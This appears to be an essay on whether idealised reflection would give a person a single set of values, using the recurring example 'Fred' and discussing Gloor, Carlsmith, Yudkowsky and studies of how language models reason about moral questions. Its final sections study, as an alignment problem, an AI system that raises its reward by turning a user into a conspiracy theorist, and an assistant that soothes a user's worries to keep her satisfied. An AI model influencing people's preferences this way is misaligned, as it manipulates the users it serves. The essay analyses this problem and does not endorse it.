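A small bonus can test for indifference. If Fred is indifferent between two jobs, an extra $500 a year for one of them should make him choose it. If he still goes back and forth, he is not indifferent. Experimenters seldom add such a bonus. Indifference is a reasonable explanation of many changed choices between similar gambles, but not of the original keyboard prices, which differed by about $40, because few people are indifferent to $40.

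Group averages also make it harder to draw conclusions about one person, but they do give some information about individuals. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's version of the disease problem, each student read one of two wordings, assigned at random, and the share choosing the risky programme differed by 40 percentage points between them. If each student had a definite answer to each wording, then at least 40% of them would have answered differently had they read the other one. The figures don't identify those students, and they cover only first answers. The same calculation would work for answers given after a year of reflection, if a study collected them.

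The best hope for long-run agreement is that reflection corrects its own errors. Wei Dai's LessWrong post *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* asks whether people would reach the same values from a wide range of flawed starting points. One commenter guesses that they would, provided the process is careful. Such a process looks for errors in its own reasoning, using its current idea of an error, and may remove errors faster than it adds them. The commenter thinks that broad principles of learning are easier to get right than particular values, and that good principles tend to improve themselves.

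This seems right about many mistakes. If Fred checks his facts and listens to critics, he will eventually find the misprinted salary whichever newspaper he reads first. But the same commenter suspects that the range of safe starting points is wide in some directions and narrow in others, and Wei Dai gives examples of where it might be narrow. Some people have no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs, or admire others for being certain, and an extra thousand years might only make such a person more certain.

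Self-correction could also have several possible outcomes. Another commenter asks whether a series of steps, each reasonable to the people taking it, might end in any of several stable outcomes, and would be astonished if there were only one. That comment is about generations of people and AI systems shaping one another, which leaves far more room for accidents than one person's reflection does. But the point about reasonable steps also applies to Fred, as his job offers showed.

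### Why the dependence might grow

Because laboratory conditions differ from ideal ones, experiments could also miss disagreement that idealised reflection would produce. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people's moral views will come together, compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot must still be close together after 10 metres, but after 100 miles a slight difference in direction can leave them very far apart.

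The walkers in the essay stand for different people, but they could also stand for two runs of Fred's reflection. If their directions differ by one degree, they are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and nearly 3 kilometres apart after 100 miles. So if two runs agreed after an afternoon of reflection, that would be weak evidence that they would still agree after a thousand years. The comparison doesn't show that they would disagree, because it assumes that nothing brings the walkers back together. If different lines of reflection tended towards the same conclusions, the two runs would end up agreeing despite their early differences.

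Longer reflection also involves more choices that could lead to different answers. Forethought expects that advanced technology will let some people stay as they are, while others enhance their bodies or upload their minds and then rebuild themselves in many different forms. They may also rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities. None of the participants in the experiments on framing or values could do anything like this. If Fred could edit his own capacity for boredom, he would have to decide whether to do so, and his decision would affect how he makes the next one.

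Even the surroundings would matter. Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, imagines a comfortable house by a lake, where a person has unlimited time, a superintelligent adviser that tries to be neutral, and the means to run simulations of themselves. These are about the best conditions anyone could ask for, but Gloor points out that someone still has to settle the details:

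- *Company.* Years alone may make Fred lonely and bored. If he brings in friends, he may want to impress them, or give their values extra weight because he loves them.
- *Competition.* Without rivals, Fred may think more honestly. He may also drift towards extreme values that would never motivate him in ordinary life.
- *Urgency.* The outside world is on pause, so there is nobody to rescue. Some people devote themselves to a cause because they are desperate to stop something terrible. In the house, Fred may treat the same question more like a novel he has always meant to write.
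- *Advice.* A neutral adviser still has to choose its words and decide what to mention first.
- *Escape.* Fred may find the number of options so overwhelming that he fixes his values just to be done with it.

There is no neutral way to set these details, since Fred must reflect either alone or in company, and with or without some sense of urgency. Ideal conditions would remove many laboratory influences but would also bring new ones. Gloor offers no measurements of how much any of them would matter, so the list shows where Fred's reflection could diverge but isn't evidence that it would.

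Extra time also raises the problem of when to stop. Gloor distinguishes open-minded reflection, in which a person goes on learning without settling on anything, from conservative reflection, in which they protect the convictions they have. Someone who stays completely open-minded never finishes, so they have to start forming convictions at some point. If there were an independent truth about value, the right moment would be when they could recognise it. Otherwise no moment is obviously right, and a Fred who commits early may end up with different values from a Fred who waits.

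Agreement may hold only over modest amounts of reflection, and Forethought describes how this could happen. Some people think a good life is a pleasant one, and others think it is one in which people get what they want. Both can agree that health is good, because healthy people usually have more pleasure and achieve more of what they want. Once everyone is healthy and technology can serve either aim more precisely, the two aims diverge. Pursuing pleasure might lead to undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires left, while pursuing the satisfaction of desires might lead to a life full of difficult projects.

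Two runs of Fred could diverge in the same way. One might give slightly more weight to pleasure and the other to achievement, yet for years both would recommend more sleep and a shorter commute. Anyone who compared them during those years would find that they agreed closely.

In a passage quoted in Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares moral systems to train lines near San Francisco. Several lines share track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so for that stretch it doesn't matter which train you take. After that, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Alexander thinks moral systems agree about familiar cases, such as stealing from the poor, because people built them all to fit those cases, and that they disagree about extreme ones.

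Carlsmith calls the belief that most people would converge on similar enough values "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". The hypothesis is more plausible for two runs of Fred, because they have much more in common than two people do, but it is still empirical. Carlsmith also describes, as an unappealing extreme, someone so worried about small differences in values that they distrust even their own later selves, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. How much a slight change matters depends on what Fred does with the result. It would probably make little difference to his choice of flat, but it might matter more if he were redesigning his own mind.

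Calling an influence a bias assumes a standard, as the choice between calm and strong emotion showed. A defender of a single answer therefore needs such a standard to argue that loneliness, flattery and a badly worded question are biases, which ideal reflection would exclude by definition. Nearly everyone would exclude the effect of wording, but it is much harder to say whether a friend's influence distorts Fred's values or is part of how he forms them. If anything that makes two runs of Fred differ counts as a bias, uniqueness is true by definition and tells us nothing about him.

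### The same test for evidence of convergence

Evidence that people's preferences converge comes from the same sort of people and conditions as evidence of framing effects. If an hour in a laboratory is too short to show that framing effects last, it is also too short to show that repaired preferences last.

Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people often changed their choices to fit a rule they had accepted. Their experiment resembles idealised reflection more than most framing experiments do, in that participants saw their own inconsistencies and knew what they were deciding. It is good evidence that reflection removes some inconsistencies. It would count against step 3 only if it showed that the same person resolves their inconsistencies in the same way whatever the procedure. It can't show this, because each participant went through only one procedure.

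The procedure may matter a good deal. Herweg and colleagues note that experiments on repair all involve some "education" or "preaching", since the researchers either explain the axioms or argue about them. For example, many of Humphrey and Kruse's participants moved towards or away from an axiom depending on which argument they read.

Benjamin and colleagues came closer to the right test by having the same students reconsider their choices twice, a few weeks apart. The students' reconsidered choices matched across the two occasions slightly more often than their initial choices did. This is some evidence against step 3, but after so short a gap, some students may have remembered how they resolved a conflict the first time. They also followed the same procedure both times, so the study tested whether one method is repeatable, not whether different methods agree.

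Deliberative polls last longer, and their small groups had little systematic influence on members' final views, which gives some support to a single answer. But neither the polls nor the long-term studies of values compare different methods of reflection for the same person.

A single lasting disagreement would be enough to refute complete uniqueness and make the weak reading of step 3 true. An extrapolation method involves so many choices that the weak reading is very likely to be true. The evidence is much less decisive about the strong reading, because it doesn't show whether Fred's most important preferences would be among those that vary.

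### An experiment that would bear directly on step 3

The ideal experiment would put many copies of Fred through different methods of reflection and compare their final preferences. In Gloor's similar thought experiment, the house by the lake, a person could run near-copies of themselves who meet the same community in San Francisco or in Oxford, or who read the philosopher Derek Parfit before or after LessWrong. The copies would then write up what they had learned. Forethought expects that advanced AI will let each person run billions of such reflections, each covering millions of years.

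Such an experiment would need several safeguards to test step 3.

The researchers should decide in advance which methods are admissible and which questions to ask. Otherwise they could disqualify any method that gave an awkward answer.

Every copy of the person should eventually hear every argument and read every book, but in different orders. If one copy never reads Parfit, its disagreement with the others might show only that it lacked information.

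Several copies should go through the same method in the same order. Any disagreement among them shows how much results vary by chance, and differences between methods count only if they are larger than that variation.

When copies disagree about two options, the researchers should make one option slightly better and ask the copies again, to distinguish real conflicts from ties.

Comparing the copies after a day, a month, a year and a century would show whether their disagreements were shrinking, levelling off or growing.

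The copies of Fred should not talk to one another until the researchers have recorded each copy's views. Otherwise, they might agree only because they had struck a bargain or followed the most confident copy. They could then exchange reports, which would show whether learning about the other paths removes the disagreement.

Two sets of invented results show how to read the outcome:

| Pairs of copies | Agreement if the path hardly matters | Agreement if the path matters |
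|---|---|---|
| Same method, same order | 92% | 92% |
| Same method, different order | 91% | 80% |
| Different methods | 91% | 65% |

The choice of method adds almost nothing to the effect of chance in the first set of results, but order and method both matter in the second. If those second figures stayed the same from one century to the next, after the copies exchanged reports and the researchers set aside the ties, step 3 would be true of Fred. Gloor would call his values under-defined, meaning that all the facts about him would not determine one correct account of what he values. If the lower figures rose to 92%, step 3 would be false for these questions and methods. The remaining 8% would still be evidence that chance affects some of his preferences.

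Nobody can copy Fred yet, and he can't reflect twice from the same starting point, because the first attempt changes him. But researchers could run a weaker version of this experiment with ordinary people. They could record each person's views in detail, randomly assign people to different methods of reflection or different orders of reading the arguments, and follow them for a year, making sure that everyone had seen all the material by the end. Suppose 60% of those who read the arguments in one order ended up putting family before career, compared with 40% of those who read them in the other order. At least a fifth of the participants would then have reached a different view if they had been in the other group. About 100 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large.

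This version would cover only one year of reflection rather than a thousand, and it couldn't identify which people were affected. But it would involve serious reflection on a question that matters, and it would compare the end points of different methods. None of the existing experiments on reversals, framing or value change does both.

### Language models as guides and copies

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) draws on a randomised trial in which some people reflected on their careers by answering fixed questions in writing, while others did the same four activities in conversation with an AI agent. Both groups reflected for four days and had a follow-up a month later. Step 3 needs this kind of comparison between two methods of reflection on a question like Fred's. However, the daily surveys asked about things such as whether people had a clear view of their future, and two Freds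 could be equally clear about different careers.

A language model might also stand in for the copies. Given enough of Fred's opinions, it could quickly simulate him reflecting in a hundred different ways. But the results might show how the model reflects rather than how Fred does. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports that AI agents built from real participants in a deliberation did not change their opinions in the way the real public had. Much of the change in the agents' opinions could also occur without any discussion between them.

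Models also show order effects. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) inferred how models rank moral principles from their choices in dilemmas. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or created violations of consistency, in 26 of 30 sets. In one set, the principle Grok had ranked first fell to second from last. If a simulated Fred's answers changed with the order, one would have to work out how much of the difference came from Fred and how much from the model.

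More deliberation doesn't reliably solve this. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' verdicts on who is to blame in personal conflicts varied with how the question was asked, even in models that reason at length before they answer. One of these, QwQ-32B, kept raising alternatives with the words "but wait" without settling on consistent conclusions. The researchers examined the reasoning of models including DeepSeek R1, from early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Still, the result resembles step 3, because extra thought didn't remove the dependence on method.

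Training can reduce the effect of option order on a model's verdicts without making the model much less likely to side with whoever is telling the story. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on its own moral arguments. Before training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of pairs of highly ambiguous dilemmas, and afterwards in only 6.6%. But when it was given each side's account of a conflict in turn, it sided with the narrator about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%). It also became slightly more likely to accept the way a question was framed. A researcher who tested only the order of the options would have concluded that the model's judgements had become more settled.

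One could test a simulation of Fred against the real Fred before relying on it. Fred would spend a month reflecting by one method, and the model, given only his views at the start, would predict his views at the end. If its predictions were no more accurate than assuming his views wouldn't change, its hundred other reflections would provide very little evidence about him.

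## Partial agreement and what can be done with it

Suppose someone could run a hundred good simulations of Fred's reflection, and that sixty put his career first and forty put his parents first. Fred's reflection would give no single answer to that question, but the hundred versions of him would still agree about a great deal.

Much of the agreement among a person's idealised selves would probably be about what to avoid. Carlsmith doubts that many of his idealised selves would try to maximise helium or eat as many bricks as they could. He concludes that devoting his resources to eating bricks would be a mistake for him, however much those selves disagree about other things. Idealised selves can also agree in rejecting things the person has never heard of. The hunter-gatherer in Yudkowsky's example doesn't know what a paperclip is, but he still wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that covered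 the solar system in paperclips.

Requiring unanimity would be unwise, though. If one in a thousand versions of Fred ends up wanting to eat bricks, a sample of 100 versions will probably contain none of them, but a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten. The more thoroughly we explore Fred's possible reflections, the fewer things all the versions will reject. We could require only 95% agreement, but then someone has to choose the threshold and decide how to count versions that differ only slightly.

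Shared rejections also leave most of Fred's decisions open, since ruling out bricks doesn't help him choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City. Shared aims seem more useful but don't settle the choice either. All hundred versions may want him to see his parents and to do work he is proud of, but they still disagree about how much of one he should give up for the other, which was his original problem.

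Carlsmith suggests another kind of agreement. Perhaps any of his idealised selves would create a world that is better, from his present point of view, than the one he would create without further reflection. Similarly, a Fred who puts his career first could think that a well-planned life near his parents would be better than whatever today's Fred is about to drift into. If most versions of Fred thought this about one another's plans, he could do well by following any of them, even though they recommend different lives.

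### Keeping options open

People who disagree about ends often agree about postponing a decision. Yudkowsky wanted his extrapolation to leave options open wherever it couldn't predict what people would decide, and to wait for them. Suppose a firm abroad offers Fred a job and will let him put off his answer for a year. Two versions of him rate the options out of ten:

| Option | Fred who puts career first | Fred who puts parents first |
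|---|---|---|
| Take the job now | 10 | 2 |
| Turn it down | 2 | 10 |
| Wait a year | 8 | 7 |

Waiting is neither version's first choice, but each much prefers it to the other's first choice. If their ratings are comparable, waiting also has the highest average rating.

Putting off the decision stops being a good compromise if Fred keeps doing it. His parents will be a year older, and if he asks for a second extension the firm may withdraw the offer, in which case he will have turned it down without deciding to. Some good things also require people to give up other options. A man who is always ready to leave his wife doesn't have the marriage he could have had if he had decided to stay.

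### Warnings and instructions

When Fred has to act before his idealised versions agree, Yudkowsky's rule is to give their warnings more weight than their instructions, as in his cheesecake example. Yudkowsky also thought that a warning needs less agreement, and can come from more distant future selves, if it rules out only a narrow range of futures. He thought an instruction needs more agreement the narrower the range of futures it would steer people into.

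One reason for this is that bad advice does much less damage as a narrow warning than as a narrow instruction. Suppose Fred has a hundred possible lives, and we have no idea which is best. If we steer him away from one at random, we have a 1% chance of ruling out the best life, compared with 99% if we steer him into one at random.

We can't tell which kind of advice it is from the wording. "Never leave Detroit" sounds like a warning, but it excludes nearly everything Fred could do. Yudkowsky's attention to narrowness solves this problem if we can measure how wide a range of futures is, which may be difficult. Very few of Fred's hundred lives are in Detroit if we describe them by city, but perhaps half are if we describe them by how often he sees his old friends.

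Giving priority to warnings also assumes that doing nothing is fairly safe. Ernesto, the man with his hand under a boulder, will die if he heeds every warning against cutting it off. His case isn't a counterexample to Yudkowsky's rule, because the calmer Ernesto who would tell him to cut is very close to the real one, so the instruction keeps nearly all its force. The rule is harder to accept when the warning is incomprehensible and heeding it would require a large sacrifice. Suppose a version of Fred with a galaxy-sized brain warns the real Fred not to have children and can't explain why. If Fred obeyed, he would give up a large share of his possible lives, perhaps including the ones he most wants, so he could reasonably ask for much more agreement before obeying.

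Yudkowsky held human helpers to a stricter standard than AI. He thought a friend should not go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering for others' own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". But Yudkowsky didn't think a genie would be helping Fred if it explained that a wish would kill him and then granted it because he insisted.

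### A parliament of Freds

One could let Fred's versions negotiate instead of looking for what they already share. In crazy88 and Muehlhauser's parliament model, adapted from an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a computer simulates many versions of one person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths. Some of these versions form a parliament, where they vote on choices and trade with one another.

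The parliamentary model avoids three of Sobel's four objections. Fred's advisers at different dates may still disagree, but voting and trading combine their views into one. Sobel's two objections to the amnesia procedure don't apply, because no member has to live every life and forget each in turn. The model doesn't clearly avoid the objection that an adviser used to perfection might think Fred better off dead, because every member of the parliament could think so.

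However, if some lives can be judged only by living them, no member of the parliament can compare their own life with all the others, and members may vote on mistaken beliefs about lives they haven't led. The essay concedes that this could make the parliament fail as a definition of Fred's good. It may still be useful as evidence, and both writers say they would know more about what they value if they learned how their own parliaments had voted.

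A small example shows what trading can achieve. Fred's parliament has three members, and each has a pet proposal that the other two mildly dislike:

| Proposal | Career Fred | Family Fred | Sailing Fred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job abroad | +5 | −1 | −1 |
| Spend every summer with his parents | −1 | +5 | −1 |
| Buy a boat | −1 | −1 | +5 |

If members vote on each proposal separately, all three fail by two votes to one, and everyone scores 0. If Career Fred and Family Fred agree to support each other's proposals, both proposals pass. Those two then score 4 each, while Sailing Fred scores −2. If all three support all the proposals, they score 3 each.

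Any two members therefore do best by leaving out the third, and the result is again path-dependent because it depends on which two strike a deal first. Requiring unanimity would prevent this, because the only package that benefits everyone is all three proposals together. Depending on its rules, the parliament produces no changes, one of three pairs of changes, or all three.

The members may still agree on some rules. Carlsmith points out that people who can't settle on a voting procedure may still all reject one that makes everyone lose horribly. Fred's three members would all prefer the unanimity rule to voting without trades. They would even prefer it to majority rule with trades if each were equally likely to be the one left out, since their average score under majority rule would then be 2 rather than 3. But if Career Fred and Family Fred already expected to make a deal, they would vote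 for majority rule.

Choosing the members raises the same difficulty. If we replace Sailing Fred with a second Career Fred, the job passes without any trading. Someone has to decide how many members to draw from each period of Fred's life and from each path. crazy88 and Muehlhauser note that random selection might not work, because if most of the lives open to Fred would drive him mad, mad members could decide the vote. Excluding mad or brainwashed members requires standards for sanity and brainwashing, so choosing the members already requires at least part of an extrapolation method.

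Yudkowsky, commenting on the essay, thought the parliament's appeal was practical, since a computer could follow or approximate the procedure even if it isn't a plausible theory of what value ultimately is. That seems right. A parliament is a sensible way to reach a decision when Fred's versions disagree, but its decision does not show that there was a single answer all along.

### Betting on convergence

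Fred doesn't know whether the idealised versions of him would disagree. He could argue that he should act as if they would agree, and let reflection overrule his present views. If all good methods of reflection lead to the same answer, he would miss it by sticking to his current opinions. If they don't, all the outcomes have equal standing and he loses nothing by deferring to reflection.

Gloor replied that this argument works only for people who haven't yet made up their minds. Someone with firm convictions may lose something they think is worth fighting for, in exchange for the fairly arbitrary result of one procedure. These invented scores, out of ten and by Fred's present lights, show the difference:

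| Fred's choice | If the methods converge | If they diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided Fred follows reflection | 10 | 5 |
| Undecided Fred goes with his best guess | 4 | 5 |
| Convinced Fred follows reflection | 10 | 5 |
| Convinced Fred keeps his conviction | 4 | 8 |

Undecided Fred should follow reflection if there is any chance that the methods converge. Convinced Fred gains 6 points by following it if they converge and loses 3 if they diverge, so he should follow it only if he thinks the probability of convergence is more than a third.

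Even if Fred is convinced of his values, he could object that it is arbitrary to prefer them when other equally careful versions of him would reject them. Gloor compares him to an athlete who has set their heart on running marathons. "Fit" can also describe a sprinter, but learning this needn't make the athlete give up marathons. The comparison is persuasive if Fred has understood his options, but less so if he only feels that he has. Experiments on how people predict their own change give him some reason to doubt that his present values are final. Gloor accepts that people have often been confident and badly wrong about morality, and thinks this is a good reason to expect more surprises.

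The argument for betting on convergence also leaves out the time that reflection takes. If Undecided Fred spends his parents' last years working out whether to spend more time with them, he loses the chance to do so.

Fred can follow reflection on some questions without following it on all of them. Gloor suggests procedures that protect a person's convictions while developing the parts of their views that are still unclear. For example, Fred could treat caring for his parents as settled and reflect only on where to live and how much to work. Carlsmith agrees that confidence is a reason for this caution, but adds that even people who are very unsure of their values might reasonably want it.

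### An AI system that changes the person it serves

A further problem for an AI assistant meant to help Fred is that its actions may change what he wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI system's actions change the state of the world and a fixed reward function scores each step. They then let the reward function vary with the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step in which action a turns situation s into s′. The AI's actions can change θ as well as s.

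Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it then does nothing, he returns to normal. Ordinary Bob gives +10 points to each step in which the system does nothing and −100 to each step in which it shows him a theory, including steps in which he is already a conspiracy theorist. Conspiracist Bob gives −100 to doing nothing and +100 to being shown a theory.

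Suppose Bob starts out ordinary and the system runs for three steps. Its best policy depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| Whose scores count | Never show theories | Always show theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at the start | 10 + 10 + 10 = **30** | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = **100** |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = **300** |

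If Bob scores each step by the preferences he has at the time, the system has a reason to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because his later enthusiasm outweighs his first objection. Making ordinary Bob object more strongly only delays this. Even if he gave the first theory −1,000, converting him would still give a higher total score over 13 steps or more. If the final Bob scores every step, ordinary Bob's objection doesn't count at all.

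Following the initial Bob's preferences gives the result most people would want here, but only because he starts out ordinary. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him theories and pull him back whenever he began to lose interest. The initial self can also be a poor guide to what the person would enjoy. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A system that served this ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

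Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One uses the preferences that Bob would have had if the system had never acted. This would allow him to change, but the system could never help him change for the better faster than he would alone. Another forbids the system from influencing how his preferences change, and in most of their examples the system can then do nothing useful.

ParetoUD, one of the paper's own objectives, comes closest to acting on shared preferences. The system may follow a policy only if every self that Bob might become considers it at least as good as doing nothing. Among those policies, it must choose one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. Suppose the system could also remove a virus from Bob's computer, and both Bobs would give that 15 points. ParetoUD would allow the removal, but never the conspiracy theories. In the original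 example, which has no virus, it allows the system only to do nothing. Like a parliament with a unanimity rule, ParetoUD is safest where the selves agree and of little use where they don't.

Carroll and colleagues include Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition among the eight, as a case of choosing one privileged reward function and judging everything by it. They see nothing wrong with this if the chosen function leads to good behaviour. If idealised reflection gave a single result, that result would be an obvious candidate, but they doubt that such a function exists for each person, or that anyone could reach it if it did. Serving the right function could also turn the person into someone who rejects it, as would happen with the poet.

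They conclude that every objective either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious. Their examples are too simple to show how often either happens, but one failure is enough to show that an objective isn't always safe. These problems arise even though they assume that the system knows all of a person's reward functions and how those functions change, so missing information isn't the cause.

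We also can't tell from the scores alone which influence is welcome. In another example, with exactly the same structure and scores as Bob's, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob, so their judgment must depend on something that isn't in the scores.

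Later work has mostly tried to identify that missing element. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers whether an AI should follow a person's latest moral preferences, their earlier ones or some combination, and argues that the answer depends on why the preferences changed. If they changed because the person had thought about all the available information, the AI should follow the change. If the cause was less respectable, the AI might ignore it. The distinction is sensible, but it requires a standard for good and bad causes, as choosing an extrapolation method does.

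*Constructive Alignment* (2026) questions whether there is a settled preference to follow. It describes preferences as having several layers, from passing wants to long-term commitments, and holds that people construct them partly through their dealings with AI systems. It is then unclear which layer should have authority. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a whole population rather than one user, and examines the interaction between following people's current preferences closely and changes in their surroundings and social networks. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) lists change over time as a central challenge. It reports one proposal to judge an AI by how satisfied the parties are with a whole course of events rather than with each output. That takes earlier and later selves into account, but someone still has to decide how much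 weight to give each.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's approach relies much less on extrapolation. In October 2026 the company reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI wants its models to help people pursue what matters to them, within limits it sets, and to treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what that is.

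OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how past conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what someone wants. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, nevertheless judges the new version to be similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

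This policy stays close to the person's actual decision, which Yudkowsky called "ground zero". It lets a model tell Fred that the diamond is in box B, but not plan his life around what he might want after a thousand years of thought. That is reasonable if longer extrapolations might disagree, because the choice of method can make less difference over a shorter extrapolation.

One person's instructions can still conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order her some fast food. Both instructions are clear. The assistant could treat the earlier one as a warning, remind her of it, and let her decide. If she still wants the food after the reminder, most friends would let her have it. It would be harder to defer to her if the assistant had spent the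 past few months soothing her worries about her health because that kept her satisfied. The assistant would then have partly caused her request.
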